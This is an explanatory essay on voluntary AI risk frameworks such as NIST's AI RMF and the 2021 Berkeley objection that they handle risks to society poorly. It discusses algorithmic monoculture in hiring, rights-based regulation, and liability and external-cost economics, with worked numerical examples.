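# Voluntary AI risk frameworks and risks to society: the gap, and the case for guidance, audits and certification

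## Voluntary AI risk frameworks and the 2021 objection to them

A voluntary AI risk framework is a published method that an organisation can choose to use to find and manage the risks of its AI systems. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and technical standards. NIST wrote it for organisations in any industry, whether they build AI systems or only buy and run them. In 2021, while NIST was still collecting ideas for the framework, six researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, told the agency that a voluntary framework would have serious trouble with risks to society at large. They suggested coordinated guidance, structured audits and certification to make up for this.

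### How the AI RMF came about

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, Congress gave NIST two years to work with companies and other agencies on a "voluntary risk management framework" for trustworthy AI. Under the provision as it now stands in the U.S. Code, NIST must provide guidelines and best practices for building such systems, assessing them and reducing their risks. It must also set common definitions for terms such as safety, fairness and explainability, and provide case studies. NIST may not use the framework to require particular technology products or services.

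The same provision gives NIST very little power over anyone. The agency can support research on measurement, produce data sets for AI research and help write standards that others adopt by consensus. It cannot, under this provision, inspect or fine companies or keep products off the market.

NIST asked the public for ideas for the framework on 29 July 2021, in a Federal Register notice (2021). It wanted the framework to be "risk-based, outcome-focused, voluntary, and non-prescriptive", meaning a catalogue of good outcomes and ways to reach them rather than one set of requirements for everyone. It also wanted the text to be "law- and regulation-agnostic", so that an organisation could use it under whatever laws already applied. NIST named its own Cybersecurity and Privacy Frameworks, both voluntary, as models for the open drafting process. Comments were due on 19 August, but people asked for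 more time and NIST (2021) moved the deadline to 15 September. NIST then held three workshops and published a concept paper and two drafts before releasing version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, a few weeks after the two-year deadline.

Some people who advise companies on AI thought the lack of compulsion was a strength. In an interview carried by AIwire (2023), Andrew Burt, a lawyer and co-founder of the firm BNH.ai, said that being "voluntary, not regulatory" was part of the framework's advantage, and he expected it to set the standard anyway. This view has some merit, because a company can adopt parts of the framework without waiting for a legislature, and NIST can change it as the technology changes.

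### Risk, risk tolerance and enterprise risk management

In *Framing Risk* (2023), the first chapter of the AI RMF, NIST defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. NIST does not say how to combine the two, but the usual way is to multiply them. A harm that is certain to strike ten people this year then scores the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm to ten thousand people, since both average ten people a year. The two look very different to a manager, because the first turns up in every annual review and the second will most likely not happen during the manager's career.

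NIST is generous about whose harm counts. Its list runs from individuals and groups through organisations to society, the environment and the planet.

NIST defines risk tolerance as the readiness of an organisation, or of another party with a role in the AI system, to bear risk to achieve its objectives. It states that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Under the framework, an organisation should follow any limits already set by law, its profession or its industry. If there are none, it should define a reasonable tolerance and then use the framework to stay within it. NIST therefore wants an organisation to consider harms to everyone, but the organisation alone often decides how much harm is acceptable, and much of the dispute over voluntary frameworks is about this mismatch.

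Enterprise risk management is the practice of handling all the risks to an organisation's objectives in one process. NIST wants organisations to include AI risks in that process, alongside cybersecurity and privacy risks. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft written for NIST, describes how this works for technology risks in general. The lower levels of an organisation keep risk registers, which are running lists of what could go wrong, and these feed a single risk profile for the whole enterprise. In its announcement of the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), NIST explains that organisations should express such risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms", so that executives can compare them with non-technology risks. Someone with a budget then sees the AI risk, but sees it described as a risk to the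 enterprise.

### A hospital buys a triage tool

Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that reads a nurse's notes at the emergency entrance and scores how soon each patient needs a doctor. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work of managing such a system into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each function is split into categories and subcategories, but NIST warns that the actions are not a checklist and need not be taken in a fixed order.

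Govern applies to all of the hospital's AI, at every stage. The hospital should have written policies, people with clear responsibilities, and a schedule for reviewing the whole process. One subcategory, Govern 1.3, calls for procedures that set how much risk management a system needs "based on the organization's risk tolerance", as quoted in NIST's comparison with an international standard. The hospital's board has to decide what that tolerance is.

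Under Map, the hospital works out what the tool is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt. NIST points out that the people at risk are not always the users, and here the nurse uses the tool but a mistake would harm the patient. NIST also warns that a software vendor may not know how the hospital will use its product, may measure risk by methods that do not match the hospital's, and may not be open about those methods. The warning is sound, but it gives the hospital no right to see the vendor's test results. The hospital has to negotiate that right in the purchase contract, if it has the bargaining power.

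Measure means testing. In an invented example, 800 patients a year arrive with a dangerous illness that is easy to overlook, and the nurses alone miss 48 of them. In a trial on the hospital's past records, the tool misses 40, so it looks better. But of the 200 patients who need an interpreter, the nurses miss 12 and the tool misses 18. Of the other 600, the nurses miss 36 and the tool misses 22. A hospital that follows NIST's advice will probably discover that the tool does worse for patients who need an interpreter, because NIST recommends comparing a system with the human work it replaces and looking separately at groups it may affect differently. NIST also notes that risks in real use may differ from those in a controlled test, so 40 is only an estimate of how many patients the tool would miss in practice.

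NIST does not provide a number for judging whether it is acceptable to save eight patients overall if six more are missed in a group that already has trouble making itself understood. The hospital could buy the tool, buy it only for patients who speak the local language, or refuse it.

That choice falls under Manage, where an organisation ranks its risks, decides which to reduce and which to accept, and monitors the system once it is running. NIST asks for a record of the residual risk, the risk left after the organisation has acted, which it says "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities". NIST comes closest to a firm rule when it discusses unacceptable risk. If a system is already doing people serious harm, for example, or threatens a catastrophe, the organisation should safely stop work on it and take it out of use until the risk is under control. However, the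 hospital itself judges whether the risk is unacceptable.

Two hospitals could therefore run the same trial, get the same results, keep equally careful records and reach opposite decisions, and both could truthfully say that they had used the AI RMF. A third could skip the trial. None of them has to report to NIST, and NIST does not inspect them. Other law, including medical device and negligence law, may still apply, and NIST tells organisations to obey it, but it is not part of the framework.

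### Standards, promises and laws

People use the word "framework" loosely, and several things that go by similar names work differently.

A technical standard is a specification that experts agree on in a standards organisation. Many standards contain requirements precise enough for an outsider to check whether a firm meets them. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, which NIST compared item by item with the AI RMF. Standards are usually voluntary too, unless a contract or a law requires them. NIST often helps to write standards but does not decide their final content. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), the agency is drafting a text on public documentation of AI systems, which it plans to submit to a standards organisation after public comment.

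A public commitment is a named company's promise about its own conduct. For example, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reported that technology executives signed a "voluntary framework for self-regulation" with President Trump in September 2026. A hospital can use the AI RMF without making such a promise.

A law binds people who never agreed to it, and an authority or a court can enforce it. A regulator's document may also be called a "framework". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, drew up a "supervisory framework" for examiners who evaluate how banks use AI (OCC, 2026). Like a voluntary framework, this document is not a statute, but a bank cannot refuse to be examined.

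### The Berkeley comment

The Berkeley researchers sent their comment on 15 September 2021, the last day of the extended period. They were Anthony Barrett, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Caroline Jeanmaire, Jessica Newman, Brandie Nonnecke and Ifejesu Ogunleye, from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the CITRIS Policy Lab. Most of the comment was friendly. They praised NIST for considering society as well as individuals, and suggested many improvements that would fit easily into a voluntary text, including templates for reporting incidents and more attention to how people might misuse a system.

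Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) raised the objection in one paragraph of *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artifical Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, in their answer to NIST's question about the greatest challenges in managing AI risks. They first argued that some risks with grave consequences for society are new, improbable or caused by many systems acting together, and that these can look far-fetched or like somebody else's responsibility to the people who design AI systems. Organisations also have limited money and time for finding risks, and guidance on rare disasters is less developed than guidance on ordinary faults in information systems.

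Up to this point a voluntary framework could help, and the researchers said so. NIST could direct attention to the neglected risks and could remind organisations that a role in some social harm would damage their reputation. Then they turned round. There are, they wrote, "substantial challenges in addressing risks to society within a voluntary framework". For support they quoted Louis Au Yeung, who had compared several governments' approaches to assessing AI risk in a report for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Au Yeung's argument was that AI risks "might cause physical harm or violate fundamental values", and that NIST should therefore include "more stringent elements" than it had put into its Privacy Framework. (Fundamental values are basic rights and principles, such as dignity, equality and free assembly, that many people hold should not be traded against benefits.)

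The researchers gave no example of an organisation that had followed a voluntary framework and still harmed the public, and the only authority they cited came from the centre where three of the six worked. They also did not explain why graver harms call for stricter rules, but the argument can be reconstructed roughly as follows. Under a voluntary framework, an organisation decides for itself how much risk to accept, and it has too little reason to be cautious when the harm falls mainly on other people. Society can perhaps tolerate this when the harm is a lost customer or an embarrassing leak, but not when it is an injury or the loss of a right that nobody should be able to trade away. In those cases, somebody other than the organisation must have a say. Each of these steps is open to dispute. A hospital, for example, has strong reasons of its own to be careful, because it exists to care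 for patients and risks lawsuits when it fails them.

The remedy was tentative. The researchers suggested that NIST "consider" coordinating its guidance with other policy instruments, including standards, "at least for some domains". They named three things that this could include:

- "collective proprietary attention to known risks". The phrase is obscure. It most likely means that companies would deal together with dangers they already know about, inside systems that each of them owns. With the broader call to coordinate guidance and standards, it forms the proposal for coordinated guidance.
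- structured audits, to help monitor fields of use whose workings people still understand poorly. In a structured audit an independent party examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria.
- certification before deployment in high-risk settings, which means that an authorised body would have to find that a system meets set requirements before anyone used it where failure could injure people or seriously affect their rights.

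In the hospital's case, guidance might supply the missing limit on misses, an auditor might check the trial, and a certifier might keep the tool out of the emergency department until it passed. The researchers joined these measures with "and/or" and did not say who would pay, who would choose the auditors or what would happen to a company that refused.

NIST kept the framework voluntary but conceded part of the objection in version 1.0, which says that risk management works only if an organisation has accountability, a suitable culture and the right incentives, and that using the AI RMF alone will not provide them. The agency is now revising the text after a White House plan of July 2025 called for it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, as NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) notes. In April 2026 it also proposed a companion document for operators of critical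 infrastructure, according to its main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*. Since 29 September 2026, federal agencies have been under orders to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI", though legal definitions have not changed for now, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. The AI RMF has kept its name. Because Congress wrote "voluntary" into the statute, NIST could not make the framework compulsory on its own. Compulsion would have to come from Congress, the states, regulators with powers of their own, or customers who write the framework into their contracts.

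## What makes a risk a risk to society

The scope of the Berkeley researchers' objection depends on which risks count as risks to society. A risk to society is a possible harm to the public or to shared institutions, beyond the organisation that runs an AI system and its customers.

One fault can do harm at several levels. If the hospital's triage tool misses a dangerous illness, a patient may die. If it does so more often for patients who need an interpreter, it harms a group. If a family sues, the hospital loses money and reputation, and its managers will probably notice this harm first. If people who speak the local language poorly hear about the tool and stop coming to the emergency department, a public service no longer serves part of the public. The hospital may never notice, because people who stay away leave no records.

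### Whose interest, and how many people

Barrett and colleagues asked NIST to spell out what it meant by issues on the scale of society, and suggested three overlapping classes:

- Risks to democracy and security, such as polarisation, extremism, disinformation and social manipulation. Their examples included personalised disinformation that sways elections or incites genocide, automated surveillance that suppresses dissent, and hackers who use AI to attack critical infrastructure.
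- Risks to human rights and wellbeing, including inequity, environmental damage and threats to public health. Disinformation turns up here again, because of the false claims that circulated during the COVID-19 pandemic.
- Global catastrophic risks, in which AI accidents, misuse or unintended effects harm very large numbers of people, soon or in the long term.

The list is a good reminder of what to look for, but it sorts risks by subject and includes no criterion for what makes a risk societal.

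One answer is to ask whose interest suffers. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, takes this approach in *Beyond the individual* (2021). She treats harm as a wrongful setback to an interest. If a biased facial recognition system leads the police to discriminate against a person of colour, that person suffers individual harm. All the people the system treats this way suffer collective harm, which is the sum of the individual harms, even if the victims are strangers to one another. But everyone, including people the system has never scanned, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha calls damage to that interest societal harm.

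Her other examples concern democracy and the rule of law. A campaign that profiles voters and manipulates them individually harms the election as well as the voters. Officials who rely on an AI system they cannot assess, or are too backlogged to check, weaken the rule of law even for people who never deal with their office.

An interest in equality or honest courts may still belong to individuals, as a sceptic could argue, since there is nobody else for it to belong to. This makes little practical difference to Smuha's main point, which is about who can complain. European law relies heavily on people going to court over harms to themselves, and she gives three reasons why this protects society badly. People often do not know that an AI system harmed them, or cannot prove it. The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a case. And people may have agreed to a practice that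 hurts others, as when a company uses one person's data to target somebody who never agreed to it.

Societal harm also tends to appear late and to build up through repetition. Many parties often contribute to it, including the makers of a system's parts, the staff who run the system and other organisations that use similar ones. Smuha compares this kind of harm to pollution. EU environmental law lets members of the public demand information and challenge official decisions without first showing that they suffered personally, and she wants similar rights for AI.

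Smuha's definition does not quite match the Berkeley list. In her terms, an AI accident that killed a million people would be mostly an enormous collective harm, while Barrett and colleagues would count it as a risk to society because of the death toll alone. So people use "risk to society" both for harm on a huge scale and for harm to something everybody shares. The two often occur together, but the distinction matters for risk management because deaths are much easier to count than damage to the rule of law.

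Harm on a huge scale can start without a dramatic event. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, made this point to NIST in the same round of comments. Its *Response to the request for Information* gave the example of social media recommendations that push a small share of users, perhaps 0.1%, towards extreme views. The figure is illustrative, but on a platform with 200 million users it would mean 200,000 people. A product team that studied a thousand users would expect to find one.

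The institute's other example was the self-driving car. Suppose a dangerous fault appears on average once every 10 million kilometres. A company that tests for one million kilometres has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. In a national fleet that drives 10 billion kilometres a year, the fault would appear about a thousand times a year. The institute wanted NIST to give organisations tools for estimating such totals, and to encourage monitoring after release. A voluntary framework can easily include both, since a platform or a carmaker can add up the effects of its own product, though it can't do so when the harm depends on what other companies do.

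### Five employers and one screening tool

Suppose five employers each use software to screen job applications, and each tool wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. A good applicant applies to all five. If the tools make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject her is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. If the employers all use the same tool, and it repeats its mistakes, the chance is one in ten. Out of 100,000 good applicants, an average of 10,000 would then be rejected by all five employers, compared with one if the mistakes were independent.

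No employer can see the difference, because each one tests its own tool, finds that it rejects 10% of good applicants, and records the same risk in its register either way. Somebody would need to match records from all five employers to find the harm.

The tools do not have to be identical. If half of each tool's mistakes fall on the same people and the rest are independent, all five tools will reject about one good applicant in 20. The independent mistakes add little to this figure because they rarely coincide.

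Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where a single pest can ruin a region that grows only one crop. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed that systems with shared components would more often fail the same people everywhere. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in real decisions, using records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. The records covered 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

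The software declined to recommend 42% of applications on average. The researchers treated this as a rejection, because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications and recruiters could not read them all. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected the average 42%, those figures would have been roughly 3% and 0.02%. A more careful comparison, using each position's actual rejection rate, also found that more people were rejected by every position they applied to than chance would produce.

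Most of this overlap came from the applicants' game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days. Different models gave similar weight to the same results and so produced similar decisions. Some employers shared a model, but this explains only a little of the overlap, because few people applied to two employers with the same one.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence for the five-employer example. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell which applicants were good, so they measured repeated rejections rather than repeated mistakes. Weak applicants might be rejected everywhere even if each employer had its own screener. The researchers tried to address this by reanalysing an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, and the rejections in that experiment looked independent. But the economists had invented the applicants and made them about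 equally appealing, so one would expect independent rejections even if those of real applicants are not independent.

The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But people applying to a realistic range of jobs would have to send 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

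Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make the more basic objection that the number of people without a job depends on the number of jobs. Suppose three people want two jobs. One of them will go without whether or not the firms share a ranking, and if nobody knows in advance how the tools will rank people, each has a one-in-three chance of being that person. With a shared ranking, the runner-up is rejected by the first firm but can still be hired by the second, because the top candidate has already been hired. Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared tool may make discrimination easier to detect, since everyone's result comes from one ranking.

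The five-employer example does not forecast 10,000 extra unemployed people, because other applicants would fill those jobs. The main risk is that the losses fall repeatedly on the same people. If a shared tool ranks someone low this year and again next year, she bears a burden that separate tools would have spread across more people. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), cite an argument by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman that such exclusion is unfair even if the tool is accurate overall. Long unemployment also damages health and future prospects, as Bommasani and colleagues point out.

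Employers might try to avoid it by buying from different vendors. That may not be enough if the vendors build on language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that different models tend to make the same mistakes.

The pymetrics records also contained a group harm that did not appear in the totals. US regulators may look into a hiring process if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9, which passes this test. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of applications from Black applicants.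 An employer could have found this in its own figures, but a vendor that checked only the total would have missed it.

### Physical harm

Au Yeung, whom the Berkeley researchers quoted, gave two grounds for stricter rules: physical harm and the violation of fundamental values. Physical harm, the more familiar of the two, can be irreversible, as when someone dies. It can also affect people who never dealt with the company. A pedestrian hit by a car, for example, has not agreed to the carmaker's terms of service and cannot respond by switching to another carmaker.

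Physical harm fits NIST's definition of risk, a composite of probability and consequence, about as well as anything does. People have been counting injuries for a long time. Insurers price them, courts award damages for them, and engineers can compare deaths per million kilometres in two kinds of car. Regulators can use such measures to set limits.

Counting works less well in advance. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) studied what AI developers could learn from disasters such as the Challenger space shuttle explosion. They warn that organisations often multiply together the small failure probabilities of separate parts, get a tiny number and ignore the risk. This calculation omits accidents in which every part works as specified but the parts interact badly. It also relies on the makers' own figures for their parts and assumes proper maintenance.

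Very rare events are even harder to estimate. In some complex systems, the sizes of accidents do not cluster around an average as human heights do. If heights were distributed like those accidents, most people would be very short, a few would be thirty metres tall, and someone who measured a few hundred people would badly underestimate how tall people can get. Global catastrophic risks may follow this pattern, in which case even a careful record of past injuries would be a poor guide to the worst case.

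### May anyone weigh a right against a benefit?

Fundamental values raise a different difficulty. Some people hold that it is wrong to weigh them at all, however good the numbers are. Access Now's *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* (2021) put this case to the European Commission two months before the Commission proposed its AI Act. Access Now is a group that campaigns for digital rights. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

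1. Risk-based regulation has companies weigh their own operational risks against people's fundamental rights.
2. Rights are non-negotiable, so nobody may balance them against a company's interests.
3. Companies also have a reason to play down the risks, because they want to bring products to market.
4. Some uses of AI, such as remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their bodies or faces) and automated gender detection, violate rights in a way that no safeguard can fix.
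5. To call such a use "high-risk" suggests that safeguards could make it acceptable.

Access Now concluded that the law should start from rights. Anyone who wanted to build or use an AI system would first have to show that it did not violate human rights, through a human rights impact assessment. Lawmakers would ban uses that are incompatible with those rights.

The worry about companies playing down risks is the easiest part to accept, and it isn't specific to rights. It applies equally to a company that estimates how many people its product will injure. *Human rights impact assessments for AI* (Nonnecke and Dawson, 2022), a study commissioned by Access Now, makes the same point about developers who classify their own systems. A developer who calls a dangerous system "low-risk" can escape oversight altogether. Nonnecke was also one of the six Berkeley researchers. She and Dawson accept risk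 assessment but want human rights law to guide it, because decades of court rulings and treaties have clarified what terms such as "non-discrimination" mean.

The claim that rights are non-negotiable is much more doubtful as a description of the law. Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows a law to limit a right if the limit is necessary and proportionate and either serves a public interest or protects the rights of others. Judges applying such a test ask whether the measure pursues a legitimate aim, whether a milder one would do, and whether the gain justifies the intrusion, which is a kind of balancing. The Charter even lists the freedom to conduct a business among its rights, so commercial interests are not wholly excluded.

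A weaker version of Access Now's position still holds. The Charter requires any limit on a right to respect the essence of that right, and it allows no exceptions to the ban on torture. More importantly, a legislature sets the limits and a court reviews them in public. The proportionality test therefore rebuts the claim that nobody may ever weigh rights, but it doesn't support letting a company decide in a private meeting how much of somebody else's privacy to give up for a better product.

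A risk framework can contain bans, which answers the claim that some uses cannot be made acceptable. The Commission's draft AI Act banned some systems outright and regulated others according to risk. Barrett and colleagues wanted NIST to suggest that an organisation avoid a system entirely if the danger to people's rights, values or safety was too great. The two camps are therefore closer than the slogan "rights, not risks" suggests, and Access Now itself saw a possible role for risk assessment once somebody had assessed the effect on rights.

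They still differ, however. Leufer and Hidvegi, who both helped write the 2021 article, still argue in *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the AI Act's move away from a rights-based approach weakens its protection of human rights. An important difference for a voluntary framework is that a law can prohibit a use, while NIST can only recommend that an organisation refuse it.

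### What risk regulation leaves out

In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, law professor Margot Kaminski (2023) gave a reason to be suspicious of risk regulation that does not depend on rights being absolute. She argued that lawmakers settle several questions in advance when they choose to treat harms as risks. People accept a risk, unlike a danger, for the sake of some benefit. A regulator who speaks of risk has therefore usually assumed that the technology will go ahead and that the job is to fix it. Kaminski worries that regulators then overlook the option of not using the technology at all.

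Kaminski also argues that risk regulation favours harms that people can count. It is easier to set a limit for a toxic chemical than to tell a developer to make a system fair. The draft AI Act required developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance, and she asked how anyone could do this for dignity or autonomy. Assessments tend to leave out harms that aren't quantified. They also tend to leave out people who differ from the average, because risk analysis covers whole populations and can let a large benefit to many outweigh a severe harm to a few.

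Where there are numbers, a political choice may be hidden in them. Kaminski's example is US regulators who had to turn animal tests of carcinogens in food into safe limits for people. They used a conversion factor of 100, which looked like a scientific finding but was a judgement about how to read uncertain evidence. The hospital's triage tool would involve a similar judgement, because somebody has to choose the score above which a patient sees a doctor at once, and therefore who waits. If the vendor sets that score as a technical default, neither the patients nor the hospital's board may realise that anyone made a choice.

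These criticisms apply quite directly to the AI RMF. Kaminski classes NIST's approach as enterprise risk management, one of four models of risk regulation she distinguishes, and notes that NIST does not set thresholds for acceptable risk. The criticisms apply less well to risk regulation in general because, as Kaminski also notes, US regulators ban a medicine or nuclear reactor until they judge it safe enough.

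Counting can also help reveal unequal treatment. In the invented hospital trial, the harm to patients who needed an interpreter was found only because somebody counted those patients separately. Bommasani and colleagues found the unequal treatment of Black applicants in the same way. Counting cannot settle whether a system respects equality, but without it a company can simply assert that it does.

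### Protests, a radiation machine and disinformation

Facial recognition at a protest is a hard case for anyone who hopes to manage risks by improving the technology. If 10,000 people march and the police system gives the wrong name to 1% of them, a hundred people may come under suspicion for something a stranger did. If these mistakes fall mostly on people of colour, they are also a collective harm. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of misidentified people to ten, but it would also raise the number of marchers the police correctly identify from 9,900 to 9,990.

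The better system is worse for anyone who fears being on a list. People who stay away from the next protest out of fear don't appear in any error statistics, and there is no reliable way to count them. Smuha's concept of societal harm is useful here, because when people are afraid to use their freedom to protest, even those who never meant to march lose something. A ban is a plausible response, and Access Now and 61 other organisations called for one on biometric mass surveillance. The EU's 2024 AI Act forbids the police to use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people. European lawmakers thus combined a ban with the weighing of interests that Access Now had warned against.

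A faulty medical device is nearly the opposite. The Therac-25 was a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured several patients in the 1980s. It was not an AI system, but Kroll and colleagues use it to show how people who trust a design can overlook evidence against it. Operators and regulators ignored or discounted reports of incidents because they were confident the machine was safe. Patients could not inspect the machine or undo their injuries. In Smuha's terms, most of the harm was individual and collective, and it was clearly serious even without a theory of societal interests.

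The case for strict rules on medical devices therefore rests on how severe the harm is, and would be just as good if the harm had no wider effect on society. The Berkeley comment moved from "risks to society" to "physical harm" as if they were the same. They overlap when injuries are numerous, when they fall on bystanders, or when the evidence is scattered. If ten hospitals each have one unexplained injury, each may put it down to chance, and only somebody who hears from all ten will suspect the machine. The five employers were in much the same position, but unlike the hospitals, an employer with a 10% error rate has nothing unusual to report.

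Mass disinformation fits almost every category. Barrett and colleagues listed it under both democracy and public health, and it can lead to physical harm if it incites violence or persuades people to refuse treatment. It has many contributors, and each can say, often truthfully, that its part was small. For example, one company makes the software that writes a false story, a campaign group posts it, and a platform recommends it.

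The harm is also hard to measure. A platform can count how many people saw a false story, but not how many changed their vote because of it. Smuha cites the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used Facebook data to target voters, as proof that such targeting can be used to shape political opinions. The scandal showed that people tried to do this, but it is much weaker evidence that they changed an election result.

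Disinformation is also where a rule against balancing rights helps least, because there are rights on both sides. People have a right to free expression, which protects many false statements, and a right to a fair election. A government damages free expression if it bans too much, but may damage the right to a fair election if it bans too little. Under a purely voluntary framework, the platform would decide where to draw the line, and it earns money from the attention that false stories attract.

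## Why a company's own interest covers only part of the risk

A platform that spreads a false story before an election earns money from everyone who reads the story, while most of the damage to the election falls on other people. Economists call that damage an external cost, meaning harm that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it.

External costs are the main reason to doubt that voluntary frameworks can protect society. The argument has four steps:

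1. Nobody has to follow a voluntary framework, so an organisation will follow it only as far as it sees reasons of its own to do so.
2. When an AI system harms society, part of the harm is an external cost.
3. An organisation that uses the framework decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.
4. Organisations will therefore sometimes leave out safeguards that are worth their cost to society.

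Companies prevent much harm out of self-interest, and a framework can help them notice dangers they had overlooked. The dispute is about safeguards that a company still finds unattractive after it understands the danger.

### A safeguard that costs $20 million

Suppose a company sells an AI system that helps run an electricity grid. Each year, the system has a 1% chance of causing a blackout that costs $10 billion. A backup control system would cut that chance to 0.5% and cost the company $20 million a year.

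On average, the backup prevents 0.5% of $10 billion in losses, or $50 million a year. It costs $20 million, which is less than society's expected gain, so the company should buy it.

But suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the loss, through lawsuits and cancelled contracts. The backup would then save it an average of $5 million a year but cost it $20 million, so if the company cared only about its own money, it would decline the backup.

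Making the company fully liable may not help. If it has only $1 billion to lose, the courts can take no more than that, so the backup is again worth $5 million to it. The company would need $4 billion at stake to break even, because 0.5% of $4 billion is $20 million, the cost of the backup.

A rich company that bears a tenth of the loss would buy the backup if the courts made it bear more. But heavier damages would not change what a fully liable company with $1 billion does, because it could already lose everything it has.

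Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the general case. In the model that Shavell (1983) set out in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, an injurer weighs the cost of taking care against the payment it expects to make after an accident. It follows that:

value of a safeguard to the company = Δp × q × min(h, y)

Here Δp is the fall in the yearly chance of an accident, q is the chance that victims sue if there is one, h is the harm, and y is what the company owns. The last term means the smaller of h and y. (The model assumes that a company that is sued has to pay.)

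Because the terms multiply, two moderate problems can weaken the company's incentive as much as one severe problem. If the grid company owns $6 billion and victims are certain to sue, the backup is worth $30 million to the company, so it buys the backup. If it owns more than $10 billion but has only a 50% chance of being sued, the backup is worth $25 million and it still buys. If it owns $6 billion and has a 50% chance of being sued, the backup is worth $15 million and it doesn't buy.

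The formula assumes that managers care only about average outcomes. Managers who fear bankruptcy might pay more for the backup, but Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects the opposite bias at the companies building the most advanced AI, because overconfidence is common in a young industry full of startups.

### Who decides that a risk is unacceptable?

The AI RMF supports the third step of the argument, because NIST leaves risk tolerance largely to each organisation and concedes that the framework alone will not provide the right incentives. NIST notes that industries, communities and policymakers can influence a company's risk tolerance, but the framework gives them no formal role in setting it.

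A company and the public can reasonably disagree about the same risk. A startup worth $1 billion may see a 1% yearly chance of ruin from a blackout as small compared with its chance of running out of customers, but the people who would lose power have no such reason to dismiss the risk.

NIST's advice to stop work on a system whose risk is unacceptable has the same weakness, because NIST does not say who decides what is unacceptable. The grid company could conclude that a 1% chance of a $10 billion blackout isn't catastrophic, carry on, and still claim to follow the framework.

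Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, strongly agree with NIST's principle but would ideally have a regulator apply it. They propose that the developer of a high-risk system should have to show that certain risks are below limits set by the regulator. As an illustration, they suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the chance that AI-enabled biological weapons lead to a major threat to global security. They borrow the approach from industries such as nuclear power, where designers must show that a reactor's core is likely to be damaged less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers have long experience of how reactors fail, but it is much less clear how an AI developer could demonstrate a figure like 1 in 100,000. A regulator who demanded one might get a number more precise than the evidence supports.

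There are two good objections to the third step. First, the law already sets limits in some fields, such as medicine, and NIST tells organisations to obey them. Second, a company's freedom to choose its own tolerance would do little harm if it bore the whole cost of its mistakes, because it would then have the same reason as everybody else to buy the backup. The third step is therefore only as worrying as the second step, and the most obvious way to deal with external costs is to make companies pay them.

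### When the courts are enough

Liability turns an external cost into the company's own cost. If everyone harmed by the blackout could sue and collect, the company would owe the full $10 billion and would want the backup even without guidance.

Whether this works depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much liability and safety regulation each cost to run. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies these four conditions as the main grounds for choosing between the two.

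Differences in knowledge are mostly a reason to prefer liability to regulation, because a developer usually knows its own system better than a regulator does. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites research which found that developers tend to be the parties who can avoid AI harms at the lowest cost. A regulator who can't tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them. If it required the backup everywhere, a company whose worst blackout would cost $1 billion would spend $20 million a year to prevent an average of $5 million in losses, while a company that could cause a $50 billion blackout might do too little.

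But a developer does not always know the most about a risk. When five employers reject the same applicants because they use the same tool, none of them can see the pattern in its own records, but an authority that collected data from all five could. In Shavell's model, regulation can correct companies that underestimate a danger the regulator understands.

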